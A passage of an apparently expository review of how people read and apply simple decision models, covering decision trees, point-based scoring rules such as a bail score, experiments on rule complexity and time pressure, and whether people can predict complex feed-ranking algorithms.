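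A program inside CoXAM learns by trial and error which strategies work best. For wine, the simulated readers got 73.3% right by feature attribution and 48.1% by approximate calculation, which is no better than guessing, so they mostly avoided the arithmetic. For mushrooms, calculation did better than attribution, at 62.7% against 52.8%. The researchers' explanation is that the wine attributes had larger values, which are harder to multiply and add in one's head. A designer who wants people to use weights should round them to small whole numbers, like the bank's 2, 1 and 1.

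Simulated readers given a mixture of trees and weights chose between them based on time. For wine, they preferred the tree because path tracing took 9.1 seconds and feature attribution took 11.1, although feature attribution was slightly more accurate. If *γ*, the penalty per second, is 0.01, for example, the extra two seconds cancel out a gain of two percentage points in accuracy.

CoXAM also gives a reason why trees are hard to remember. It stores each weight as one chunk, but for each question in a tree it stores the attribute, the threshold and where the branch leads, plus the output at the end of the path. A path with three questions therefore takes ten acts of recall. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. A reader can still judge the balance of five weights after forgetting a sixth, but can't get to the third question in a tree after forgetting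 the second. The interviews contain recall errors, such as one student remembering a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56.

When the researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant's simulation answers, its average accuracy across the 12 combinations of data, form and display closely followed people's (r = .91). The match was looser for counterfactual questions (r = .72). As with CoAX, the researchers compared the model with the same answers they had fitted it to. The strategy percentages are also inferences, since nobody asked the 340 participants how they had reached their answers. One inference worth testing with real people is that, with trees, about 43% of counterfactual answers came from repeating an earlier change.

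The bank could use CoXAM to compare a tree with a scoring rule before it recruits officers, but not to compare a decision set with a table. CoXAM would first convert other kinds of rules to the same logical form, which would remove the differences in layout that the bank wants to test.

### Why the experiments have different winners

Almost every form has come out ahead in at least one comparison. Tables did best with the business students, but Yuan and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Subramanian and others in which trees worked better than tables when people had to work out what an investment strategy prescribed. In another experiment they cite, indented if-then-else text worked better than either trees or tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a particular action. In 2016 Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people were faster and more accurate with a decision set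 than with a *rule list*, in which each line applies only if all the lines above it have failed. In Allahyari and Lavesson's survey, students rated trees above rules, but the survey did not test whether they could use either.

Much of the disagreement about which format is easiest to understand comes from differences in the questions participants were asked. To find a tree's output for one case, a reader follows a single path and can ignore the rest. A reader who starts from an action has to find every path that leads to it, and these may be scattered across the tree. In a table sorted by decision, the corresponding rows are next to one another.

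Comparisons between forms are often also comparisons between layouts. The preference for diagrams in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues suggests that a neatly drawn tree gains an advantage over rules in running text from its layout. Aligning the text saved people 18 seconds, even though the rules and their wording stayed the same. If an experiment compares a well-designed version of one form with a plain version of another, layout alone could easily produce a difference this large, and researchers could mistake it for an effect of the form.

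The data and the conditions of use explain some of the remaining differences. The wine experiment would have found no significant advantage for weights if it had used only simulation questions with the explanations in view, and trees would have looked bad if participants had answered those questions only from memory. Experience may also matter, but no experiment here followed readers of all four forms from their first day to their hundredth.

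A bank can still use this evidence to narrow the choice before it runs its own test:

1. *Write down the question that readers will answer most often.* For decisions about one case at a time, start with a tree that has short paths. For searching or comparing many rules, start with a table or an aligned rule set. If readers often have to say what would change the output, include a scoring rule among the candidates.
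2. *Fit a small tree and a small scoring rule to the same data, and compare their accuracy on new cases.* If one of them is clearly worse, the data probably don't have the shape that suits it, and a form that people read easily is no use if it gives them wrong answers. If both do equally well, let the readers' task decide.
3. *Find out whether the model will be in view.* If it will, trees and tables are both reasonable choices. If people have to work from memory, try weights or a very short tree, and take the rule away from them during the test. A form that did well on the desk may do badly at the roadside.
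4. *Give the remaining candidates the same care in layout, and test them on the intended readers.* The first session shows how quickly people learn a form. A second one after a few weeks of use shows whether the same form still wins.

For this loan rule, this suggests a tree for officers who decide one application at a time. Auditors with a few dozen such rules would probably do better with a table. The bank can give each group its own form as long as one program generates both from the same rule. If someone edits them by hand, the officers and auditors may eventually use different rules.

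## Making a rule that can be applied quickly

An officer with the loan tree needs only one question to refuse someone who has missed a payment. The bank gains little from this speed, since the applicant won't receive any money until next week and can wait another half a minute for a decision. Speed matters more when other people are queuing, as in an emergency room or at a crowded bail hearing, or when someone makes the same decision all day. An inspector who checks 400 parts per shift and saves five seconds on each gains 33 minutes. At a military checkpoint there may be no time to look anything up. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* describes a tree that uses three questions to decide whether an approaching vehicle is hostile, based on facts such as how many people are in it and whether it slows down when told to.

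Collecting the facts needed to apply a rule also takes time, often more than reading the rule. A nurse can read a line about a blood test in two seconds but may wait an hour for the result. A rule that settles most cases without the test will therefore save more time than one that is only easier to read.

### Small rules that end early

In *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018) propose defining a comprehensible model as a set of small rules that, for expert-level understanding, must also lead quickly to a decision.

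Chen and colleagues draw on a theory of expertise that Larkin and colleagues put forward in the early 1980s. According to this theory, an expert's long-term memory holds many small rules of the form "when you see this, do that". Whatever the expert notices goes into working memory, where it triggers a matching rule without further thought. Novices lack these rules, so they fill working memory with reminders of what they still have to work out, which leaves little room for new information. Chen and colleagues conclude that people will understand a model best if they can learn it piece by piece and if each piece leads to a decision soon enough to free their memory for something else.

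This definition is a reasonable guess about what people can learn, but a model can meet it without anyone having read the model. Chen and colleagues tested how well their small models predict, but did not have readers try them.

The models were fast-and-frugal trees like the loan tree, in which every question has an answer that leads directly to a decision. Psychologists had developed such trees for quick decisions with little information. *Active learning with human heuristics* also defines them as using only a few facts, commonly three, with one question about each.

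Chen and colleagues used these trees to predict which parts of a Java program contain defects. Java programs consist of units of code called classes. For each class, the data gave about twenty measurements, such as its length, and the number of defects that came to light after release. The procedure builds a tree with four questions:

1. Split the values of each measurement into two ranges, for example at the median.
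2. Decide whether the next exit should lead to "defective" or "sound", and score each range by how well it picks out classes of that kind.
3. Turn the best range into a question. Classes in that range leave the tree with that output.
4. Repeat this with the remaining classes. After the fourth question, give any that are left the opposite output.
5. Build a tree for each of the 16 possible sequences of exits, and keep the one that scores best on the training data.

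One of the trees for log4j, a library that programs use to keep logs, comes to this:

- If the class is linked to at most four other classes, predict no defect.
- Otherwise, if a message to the class sets off more than 32 methods (small routines), predict a defect.
- Otherwise, if the class keeps any of its data private or protected, predict a defect.
- Otherwise, predict a defect if its methods have fewer than 32.25 bytecode instructions on average, and no defect if they have more.

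Anyone can follow this tree on paper, though a developer may wonder why short methods should be a bad sign. It would be harder to apply from memory, because people misremember thresholds like 32.25. But developers would hardly need to memorize it, since a computer has to calculate these measurements anyway and can apply the tree at the same time. Applying a rule in one's head is more useful when a person learns the facts before a computer does, such as at a bedside.

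To compare the trees with other methods, Chen and colleagues trained on earlier releases of ten Java systems and tested on a later one. They measured a model's distance from perfect performance as

√(((1 − *R*)² + *F*²) / 2)

where *R* is the share of defective classes that the model flags and *F* is the share of sound classes that it flags by mistake. A model that flags 80% of the defective classes and 30% of the sound ones scores 0.25, and a model that flags everything scores 0.71. Lower is better.

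The trees did better than four established methods on nearly all of the ten systems. They also did better on a measure of how many defects people find by inspecting the most suspicious fifth of the code. The results barely changed when Chen and colleagues allowed only the quarter of the measurements that developers change most often, so that a warning would give the developer something to act on. In a second task, predicting how long it would take to close a problem reported on GitHub, the trees won 43 of 56 comparisons.

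The comparison on defects favours the trees in one respect, because their procedure chooses every question by the same measure that is later used to compare the methods, while the other methods were not tuned to it. But short trees have also done well in other studies. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, found that they predicted about as well as regression and more complex methods across ten datasets. Agrawal, Tu and Menzies (2018), in *Can You Explain That, Better?*, sorted NASA bug reports by severity with a four-question tree, which did about as well as a method that uses thousands of word counts. They adopted the same definition of comprehensibility as Chen and colleagues, but went slightly further by showing the topics in their trees to people who had worked with the reports before. These people found the topics relevant and practical, but did not have to apply a tree.

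### Three questions about chest pain

The best-known fast-and-frugal tree came out of a trial of a different tool. Doctors at a Michigan hospital had to decide whether to send patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit or a regular nursing bed. According to *The power of simplicity*, they sent about 90% to the unit, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, although only about 25% of patients had a heart problem that warranted it. So at least 65 of every 100 patients went there unnecessarily. The unit became overcrowded, and care grew worse and more expensive.

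One attempted solution was the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a chart of some 50 probabilities used with a pocket calculator. It allocated patients better than the doctors did, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, tested the instrument by giving junior doctors cards with the probabilities only in alternate weeks. Among the 89 patients with suspected heart trouble that year, the cards made no significant difference to who went to the coronary care unit (odds ratio 1.05, p > .5).

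The doctors had started sending fewer patients to the unit at least six months before the trial, after a talk on how the instrument worked (odds ratio 0.165, p < .001). If the unit had been taking 90% of patients until then, an odds ratio of 0.165 would lower the share to about 60%. The doctors now sorted patients as accurately as the instrument could at its best, whether or not they had the cards. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had drawn the doctors' attention to the right facts. The study had no comparison hospital, so something else may have changed at the same time.

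If knowing the right facts is enough, a tool needs to contain little else. Green and Mehr's tree has three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a particular stretch of the heartbeat's trace? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. Otherwise, is chest pain the chief complaint? If not, choose a nursing bed.
3. Otherwise, does the patient have any other warning sign from a short list, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, choose coronary care; if not, a nursing bed.

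A patient with no ST change whose main complaint is breathlessness gets a nursing bed after two questions, even if they have had a heart attack before. The doctor never gets to the third question, so the earlier heart attack can't change the decision. Stopping early saves time, but it also leads to mistakes.

A *miss* is sending someone who needs coronary care to a nursing bed, and a *false alarm* is sending someone to coronary care unnecessarily. A designer can make one of these mistakes less common and the other more common by changing the exits while keeping the questions and their order. The three facts make eight combinations, and the table shows how many of them lead to coronary care.

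| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Who goes to coronary care | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | Coronary care | Anyone with at least one of the three signs | 7 |
| Coronary care | Nursing bed | Anyone with an ST change, or with both other signs | 5 |
| Nursing bed | Coronary care | Anyone with an ST change and at least one other sign | 3 |
| Nursing bed | Nursing bed | Only patients with all three signs | 1 |

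Green and Mehr's tree is the one with five combinations. Any patient sent to coronary care under one row is also sent there under every row above it, so moving up the table never adds a miss or removes a false alarm. How many patients this affects depends on how common each combination is. A hospital that considers a missed heart attack much worse than an unnecessary night in the unit would choose a row from the top of the table.

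Chen and colleagues used the data to choose the exits. They selected the best tree for each combination of ten systems, two measures of success and two sets of measurements. In 39 of these 40 selections, the first exit led to "defective". The most common pattern, selected 14 times, first flagged an obviously suspicious group, then cleared three groups in a row and flagged whatever was left.

The 1997 trial tested the probability cards, so it doesn't show that doctors decide faster or better with the tree. More recent hospital research has a similar gap. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* (2022) proposes two trees for finding patients at risk of confusion after surgery. The postoperative tree has three questions, about the length of the anaesthesia, the patient's age and other illnesses, and it predicted better than a larger tree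 and logistic regression. The researchers expect staff to memorise the trees easily, which is plausible with three questions but still needs testing. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* updates the trees with routine hospital data. When several trees predicted about equally well, the researchers preferred those that used fewer facts.

### Points that people can add up in their heads

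A scoring rule has no early exits, but it can still be quick if it has few facts and small whole numbers. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, describe a way of making such rules that needs only basic statistics. The designer chooses the largest number of facts, *k*, and the largest number of points for any fact, *M*. The method, *select-regress-and-round*, then has three steps:

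1. *Select.* Start with no facts and add the most useful one, then the one that improves the prediction most when combined with it, and so on up to *k* facts.
2. *Regress.* Fit a logistic regression to find a weight for each fact. Jung and colleagues use a version that pulls the weights towards zero and drops facts that contribute too little.
3. *Round.* Rescale the weights so that the largest becomes *M* or −*M*, and round each one to the nearest whole number.

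If β*ⱼ* is the fitted weight of fact *j*, its points are

*wⱼ* = round(*M*β*ⱼ* / max |β*ᵢ*|)

Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2, 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1, and *M* is 3. Multiplying each by 3/1.2 gives 3, 1.75, −0.75 and 0.25, which round to 3, 2, −1 and 0. The last fact drops out of the rule, leaving the reader three small numbers to add.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 22 public datasets with 11 to 93 facts about each case. They chose only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve, which excluded tasks such as recognising images. They compared the models by *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With at most five facts and points between −3 and 3, the simple rules averaged 87%, about the same as logistic regression with all the facts. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, reached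 92%.

They also compared their method, select-regress-and-round, with SLIM, a program that searches directly for the best whole-number points. Both averaged 86% accuracy. SLIM had up to six hours per model, while select-regress-and-round produced its rules almost instantly.

To explain why rounding does so little harm, they treat the simple score as the full model's score plus random noise. If the full scores follow a bell curve of the same width for positive and negative cases, then

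AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + *γ*))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, Φ⁻¹ reverses this, and *γ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each group. If the full model has an AUC of 90%, noise with a quarter of that variance lowers it to 87%. Noise with the same variance lowers it to 82%. Jung and colleagues call performance comparable up to that point, which is generous if the decision is about someone's liberty.

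The main example that Jung and colleagues use is bail. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home on a promise to return or must pay bail, which many can't afford. In the jurisdiction the researchers studied, judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. The researchers used two facts that experts know to be predictive, age and earlier missed court dates, and allowed up to 10 points for each.

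| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

With a threshold of 10.5, the court releases everyone who scores less and sets bail for the others. A 23-year-old with one missed court date scores 6 + 6 = 12 and has to pay bail. At 26, the same person would score 4 + 6 = 10 and be released.

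Once the threshold is fixed, the judge doesn't need to add up points. The rule is to release defendants under 26 if they have never missed a court date, those aged 26 to 30 if they have missed at most one, those aged 31 to 50 if they have missed at most two, and everyone over 50 regardless of how many they have missed. These four conditions give the same answer as the points for every defendant. The points are more convenient if a court expects to change the threshold, because the conditions would have to change with it.

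### Where the bail figures come from

Jung and colleagues estimated the effect of this rule from 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences between 2010 and 2015. The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. Under the rule, an estimated 84% would have been released without bail, and 13.6% of all defendants would have missed a court date. Over the whole range of possible thresholds, the two-fact score did nearly as well as a random forest that used 64 facts.

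The 13.6% is partly an estimate, because nobody knows what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently. Where the rule's recommendation matched the judge's decision, Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome. Otherwise, they used a statistical model's estimate of the chance that the defendant would have missed a court date. In their hypothetical example, the recommendation and decision match for three of five defendants, one of whom misses a court date. The model's estimates for the other two are 70% and 30%, so the estimated rate is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.3)/5, or 40%.

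This works if the records contain everything relevant that the judge saw. But a judge may set bail because a defendant seems evasive in court, and the model will then underestimate that person's chance of missing a court date if released. Jung and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming a hidden trait that doubles the odds of release and doubles or halves the odds of missing a court date. Such a trait typically shifted the estimates by about half a percentage point, and one with threefold effects shifted them by about one point. These shifts are small compared with a rate of 13%, but larger than the 0.3-point difference between the rule and the judges. The data are therefore good evidence that the court could release many more people with little change in missed court dates, but not that the change would be as small as 0.3 points.

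The simple rule probably had an advantage largely because it was consistent. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half, though they saw a similar mix of cases. Judges released young defendants who had missed at least four court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

Jung and colleagues describe their rules as fast, meaning that people can apply them in their heads. This is plausible, since a user only has to look up two numbers and add them. But they did not have any judges use the rule, so the study did not measure how quickly judges could apply it, how many would add correctly in a crowded courtroom, or how many would accept the result.

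### What judges do with a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment in real hearings before a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to summarise the risks that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Court employees worked out the scores. In even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation.

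The printout changed the judge's decisions very little. The judge released 705 defendants on a signature alone in the 948 cases with the printout (74.4%), and 705 in the 943 cases without it (74.8%). Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky. These results are preliminary and come from the first year of the experiment.

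Clerks did the calculation in the trial, so it doesn't show whether a judge can apply a simple rule quickly. It does show that an estimate like Jung and colleagues' 84% applies to a court that follows the rule, whereas judges who are free to ignore a score may keep deciding as before. The judge may also have had little to learn from the printout. Defendants with higher scores got stricter decisions even in cases without it, so the judge was presumably already considering similar facts.

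In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges already decide by simple rules. They analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they fitted decision trees with at most five levels, using facts such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21, a tree matched at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions.

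This figure leaves out about 18% of the cases, which Manchanda and colleagues removed because none of the good trees for that magistrate could predict them. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining 82% and none of the removed cases, it matches about 70% of the total. Always predicting that the magistrate will not release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front, would be right for 82.5% of all cases. Manchanda and colleagues also report scores that give both outcomes equal weight, and on these the trees for some magistrates still scored around 93%.

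They removed the cases because they had read the records of 100 of them and found that all involved a mistake on a form, information from outside the county, or details missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. But a judge who responds to how violent an assault was is using the kind of individual judgment that a short rule leaves out, so removing such cases makes judges look more rule-like than they are.

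The comparison between magistrates is more useful to a court considering a written rule. The same magistrate made the same decision in similar cases 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, close to a coin toss. If magistrates already use short rules, a written one may not make them much faster, but it could make them agree with each other, provided they follow it.

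### Following a rule against the clock

In the economics paper *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) studied how hard rules are to follow. He paid people to follow abstract rules about which letter to type in response to a series of random letters, then measured how much money they would give up to avoid following each rule again.

Unlike the loan rule, these rules require people to remember something from one case to the next, as do many inspection rules. For example, an inspector might check every tenth part until she finds a fault, then check every part for the rest of the shift. She has to remember which of these two situations she is in. Oprea calls each situation a *state* and a switch between them a *transition*. If the inspector also had to go back to checking every tenth part after a clean batch, the rule would have the same two states but one more transition.

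Adding a state to a rule increased its difficulty about twice as much as adding a transition. Rules were easier when they ended in a state that people never had to leave, such as checking every part for the rest of the shift, and this reduced the difficulty about as much as removing a state. People did not simplify rules that contained unnecessary states, so a designer has to remove these before anyone sees the rule. People did find a shortcut when they could count events instead of keeping track of separate states.

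Practice made a rule faster and less unpleasant to follow, but the benefit mostly disappeared when Oprea made even superficial changes to the rule. So a hospital that revises its triage rule should expect experienced staff to slow down for a while. Following a rule entirely in one's head, for example to predict what someone else will do, was also harder than carrying it out step by step.

The features that made rules demanding also made them slow to apply, but were only very weakly related to mistakes. The alien experiments by Lage and colleagues had a similar result, and people could take their time in both studies.

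Gill and Qiao (2026), in *Choosing Complexity*, tested four of Oprea's rules under a time limit. People had 60 seconds to type 20 letters, or three seconds per letter, with the rule on the screen throughout. A round counted as a success only if all 20 letters were correct. In pilot sessions, 103 students followed rules the researchers had assigned.

| Rule | Rounds without a mistake |
|---|---|
| Type x until an a appears, then y for the rest of the round | 98.1% |
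| Type x until an a appears, then y until the next a, then start again | 75.7% |
| Type x until an a and later a b have appeared, then y until the next a, then start again | 51.5% |
| The same, but wait for an a, a b and another b | 43.2% |

The top two rules both have two states and are almost equally long, at 17 and 18 words in the version the students saw. With the first rule, students could stop watching for letters once they had switched to y, but with the second they had to keep watching until the end. The failure rate was about 2% with the first rule and 24% with the second. Limiting the number of words or conditions would not have distinguished between them.

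The success rates understate how accurate the typing was. Someone who gets each letter right 98.6% of the time, independently of the others, will get all 20 right in about 75% of rounds. A single lapse can also spoil several letters in a row. But an inspector who forgets which situation she is in can also get several cases wrong in a row, so a rule for repeated inspection needs to be tested on long runs of cases as well as single ones.

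In the main experiment, 307 students chose between an easier rule and a harder one that paid more for success. They chose the harder rule about half the time. Gill and Qiao estimated each student's chances with both rules and concluded that about 75% of choices were the best ones for that student. In every other case, the student chose the harder rule when the easier one would have paid more on average. Students who overestimated their score on a reasoning test chose the harder rule more often. If a hospital lets its staff choose between a short and a long version of a triage rule, some will probably pick a version they can't apply in time. Assigning the versions according to test results would be safer.

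It may be better still to have a computer do the part that people find hard. In an experiment reported in *Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023), the best procedure required people to keep track of several states, and most of them used simpler and often worse ones. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best procedure. A display could likewise show an inspector whether to check every part or every tenth one. She would then follow a more complicated rule with less effort, although she might struggle if the display failed.

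When a computer can work out the whole answer, the designer also has to decide when to show it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and showed them an AI's advice either straight away or only after they had made their own decision. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster when the advice came first. In some circumstances they were also as accurate as with later advice or none, so early advice was the better choice there.

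When people made their own decision before seeing the advice, their over-reliance on it rose marginally under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues caution that this probably depends on how much time people have for each of the two decisions. Deciding first slows people down, which can prevent errors, but in an emergency room it also makes other patients wait longer. A hospital can test with its own nurses whether to show the advice from the start or after an initial decision, as long as they have no more time per patient than on a busy night.

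## Matching the model to concepts its readers already have

Suppose the bank uses a large language model to sort customers' emails into complaints and ordinary enquiries. Nobody could trace the billions of calculations behind each answer, but a clerk could predict most of the answers by reading each email and judging whether the customer is complaining. Another program might sort the same emails by whether commas make up more than half of their punctuation. A child could apply this rule by hand, but a clerk who sees only the sorted emails might never work out what the rule is.

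People can therefore predict what an internally complicated model will do if its behaviour fits a concept they already have. This matters most when they can't read the model, or when they have stopped reading it and rely on their own idea of how it works.

### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this idea with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of the algorithms, starting with six from near the top and six from near the bottom. Participants could see each post's text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views, but nobody told them what the algorithm was. After studying the feed for at least a minute, they saw ten pairs of new posts, picked the post in each pair that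 they thought the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. They then did the same for 30 more pairs without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

The researchers expected people to do well only if an algorithm met three criteria:

- *Available:* the concept behind the ranking comes readily to mind in that setting. People who look at a social media feed think of likes, but hardly anyone thinks of commas.
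- *Compact:* people can treat the concept as a single idea, or chunk. They can merge likes, replies and views into "popularity", but they have no single idea for likes minus toxicity plus recency.
- *Aligned:* people apply the concept in the same way as the algorithm. This fails if the algorithm makes many mistakes, or if people disagree with it about what is funny.

The criteria correspond to three steps in using a mental model: noticing what a system responds to, forming a picture of it, and using that picture to predict what it will do. Whether a machine-learned model meets them depends on the reader as well as the algorithm. For example, a doctor may see five symptoms as one disease, while a patient may see them as separate complaints.

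The table shows four of the algorithms.

| What the algorithm puts first | Criterion it fails | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written posts, as scored by the language model GPT-4o | None | At least 79.6% |
| Posts in which commas make up a large share of the punctuation | Available | At most about 60% |
| Well-written or badly written posts, depending on whether the post has more likes than the median | Compact | At most about 60% |
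| Posts with many likes, after random swaps in the ranking | Aligned | Slightly above 60% |

People predicted 85% of the rankings correctly for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the other 20. The least predictable of the five reached 79.6%, and the most predictable of the 20 reached 61.6%. Two of the five were simple and ranked posts by likes or by date, while the other three used complex models to judge toxicity, factual style and writing quality. A simple calculation was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for people to predict an algorithm's rankings.

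### Why meeting two criteria was not enough

To separate the effects of the criteria, Popowski and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the answers. Leaving out a small adjustment for the recruitment website, the logarithm of the odds of a correct prediction is

−0.07 + 0.04*A* + 0.18*C* + 0.39*L* + 0.17*AC* − 0.23*AL* − 0.18*CL* + 1.83*ACL*

where *A*, *C* and *L* are 1 if the algorithm is available, compact and aligned, and 0 if it is not. The last term is the *three-way interaction*. It counts only when all three are 1, and it is the only term that differs significantly from zero.

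For an algorithm that meets all three criteria, the terms add up to about 2.1, which means a typical participant is right about 89% of the time. Without the last term, they would add up to 0.3, or 57%. For an algorithm that is available and compact but not aligned, the figure is 58%. So there was no sign that meeting two of the three criteria brings two-thirds of the benefit.

Meeting all of the criteria rather than none multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by about 9. The paper gives 6.2 for this comparison, but that figure is the effect of the interaction and leaves out the other terms.

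Most participants never formed an accurate idea of the algorithm that they could apply. The researchers asked them to describe how they thought it worked, and rated how well each description matched the real algorithm. People whose description matched completely predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, while people whose description was completely wrong predicted 55%. Of the 1,250 participants, 133 gave a description that matched strongly or completely, and 125 of those 133 had algorithms that met all three criteria. Those 125 are about half of the roughly 250 people with such algorithms, although the paper puts the share at 61%.

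When people couldn't find the right concept, they used familiar ones instead. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44% still thought it used such numbers. More than 50 people said they added more features after practice questions contradicted their original idea. Most of these longer descriptions listed features without showing how they combined, which made them hard to use and hard to disprove.

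### Right answers from a wrong idea

About 8% of all participants predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly, although their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with the real one. One woman put the post with fewer words first and scored 87%. The algorithm she was predicting subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by the views. Two people predicting an algorithm that counted words such as "I" and "we" came close to a perfect score by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

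They succeeded because the features were correlated in these posts. In the pairs for the likes algorithm, the post with more likes always had more replies, retweets and views, so any of those numbers gave the right answer.

This also affects the most striking result, the one for writing quality. Ranking the less toxic post higher gives the same order as GPT-4o's quality scores for 85% of pairs, so someone who considered only toxicity could have done as well as the average participant did with the predictable algorithms. The researchers also found that unusually few people in the writing-quality group described the algorithm completely correctly. The result still shows that people can predict a complex model, but it is weaker evidence that they did so because its scores matched their own idea of good writing.

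Predictions based on a correlation become unreliable when the correlation stops holding. In an earlier version of the study, people did surprisingly well with an algorithm that divided likes by views. Popowski and colleagues found that many of them were using other cues. In a follow-up experiment, they chose posts in which those cues no longer gave the right answer, and people's accuracy fell. The bank clerk who looks only at the payment record relies on the same kind of correlation.

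### How far the feed experiment carries

Popowski and colleagues themselves judged whether each algorithm met each criterion, with only yes or no as options. Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, they counted "achievement" as available because people often talk about success on social media, but it may not come to mind in a feed about politics. After the earlier study, they also dropped three algorithms that were hard to classify, including the one that divided likes by views, whose result had challenged their theory. It helps that they registered the new study in advance and doubled the number of algorithms. A stronger test would have outsiders rate the algorithms before anyone knew how predictable they were.

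The algorithms that failed on compactness were also extreme. Nobody would expect a reader to discover a ranking that reverses depending on the number of likes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rules that combine two or three conditions in a sensible way, like the loan rule. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know at what number of features, between one and a hundred, people stop coping.

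The test questions were easy in another respect. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Two posts picked at random would form such a pair only about 3% of the time (2 × 1/8 × 1/8). The test didn't cover the posts in between, and people and GPT-4o may well disagree about two ordinary posts even if they agree about brilliant and terrible writing.

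The study covers only one kind of algorithm, political posts, and one sitting of about 20 minutes. Participants predicted what the algorithm would do but did not have to judge whether it had made a mistake, a task that requires a mental model of when it fails.

For someone who writes a specification, the most important difference is that participants had to discover the algorithm from examples. They could have counted commas if the researchers had told them to. As with the invented chemistry of Muggleton and colleagues, a rule can be hard to discover but usable once people can read it. A bank that gives its officers a written rule has largely solved the problem of availability. The problem returns when officers learn a model from its outputs or stop consulting the written rule.

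### Intermediate concepts, with and without a name

A written rule can still contain unfamiliar concepts, and some learning programs add new ones. A program that learns the relation "grandparent" from a family tree can write four lines: a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. It can also first define a concept that covers both fathers and mothers, which people would call "parent", and then define a grandparent as a parent of a parent. But the program gives the new concept an arbitrary name, such as *p1*. Researchers call defining new concepts in this way *predicate invention*.

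In April 2016, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether such concepts help. Their participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues first reported the experiment in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2017). The students studied definitions of four family relations, each under the meaningless name *p*, and answered seven questions about each one, such as whether *p* holds between Bill and Bob. Two of the definitions each student saw included the extra concept *p1*, and two did not. Half the design used the familiar words "father" and "mother" in the definitions, and the other half replaced them with *q1* and *q2* and gave the people in the family tree two-letter codes. The researchers also asked the students to name *p*, either before or after the seven questions.

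The table shows how many conditions each definition contains without and with the extra concept, and the average scores of students who named *p* correctly and of those who named it incorrectly.

| Relation | Conditions without *p1* | Conditions with *p1* | Score with correct name | Score with incorrect name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 4 | 4 | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) |
| Grandparent | 8 | 4 | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) |
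| Great-grandparent | 24 | 5 | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) |
| Ancestor | 6 | 5 | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) |

The extra concept did not help in general. Its benefit approached significance only for great-grandparents, and only when the definition used meaningless names and the students answered the questions before thinking of a name (p = .09). This is also the only relation whose definition *p1* shortens drastically, from 24 conditions to 5. The result is weak evidence because it was not significant and was one of many comparisons, but it fits the alien experiments, where separate definitions slowed readers down when each concept appeared in only two places.

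Students who recognised the relation scored much higher. For "ancestor", those who found the right name answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 44% for those who gave a wrong one. Once a student realises that *p* means "ancestor", she can look at the family tree and ignore the definition. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, about a third wrote notes on the question sheet, and some of these notes show that students had named the concepts before answering, without being asked.

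But the students who recognised the relation may have done so because they already understood the definition. Asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers, which suggests that naming does little by itself. The evidence is better for giving readers familiar words from the start, since the researchers varied this themselves and found that it made the definitions easier to understand.

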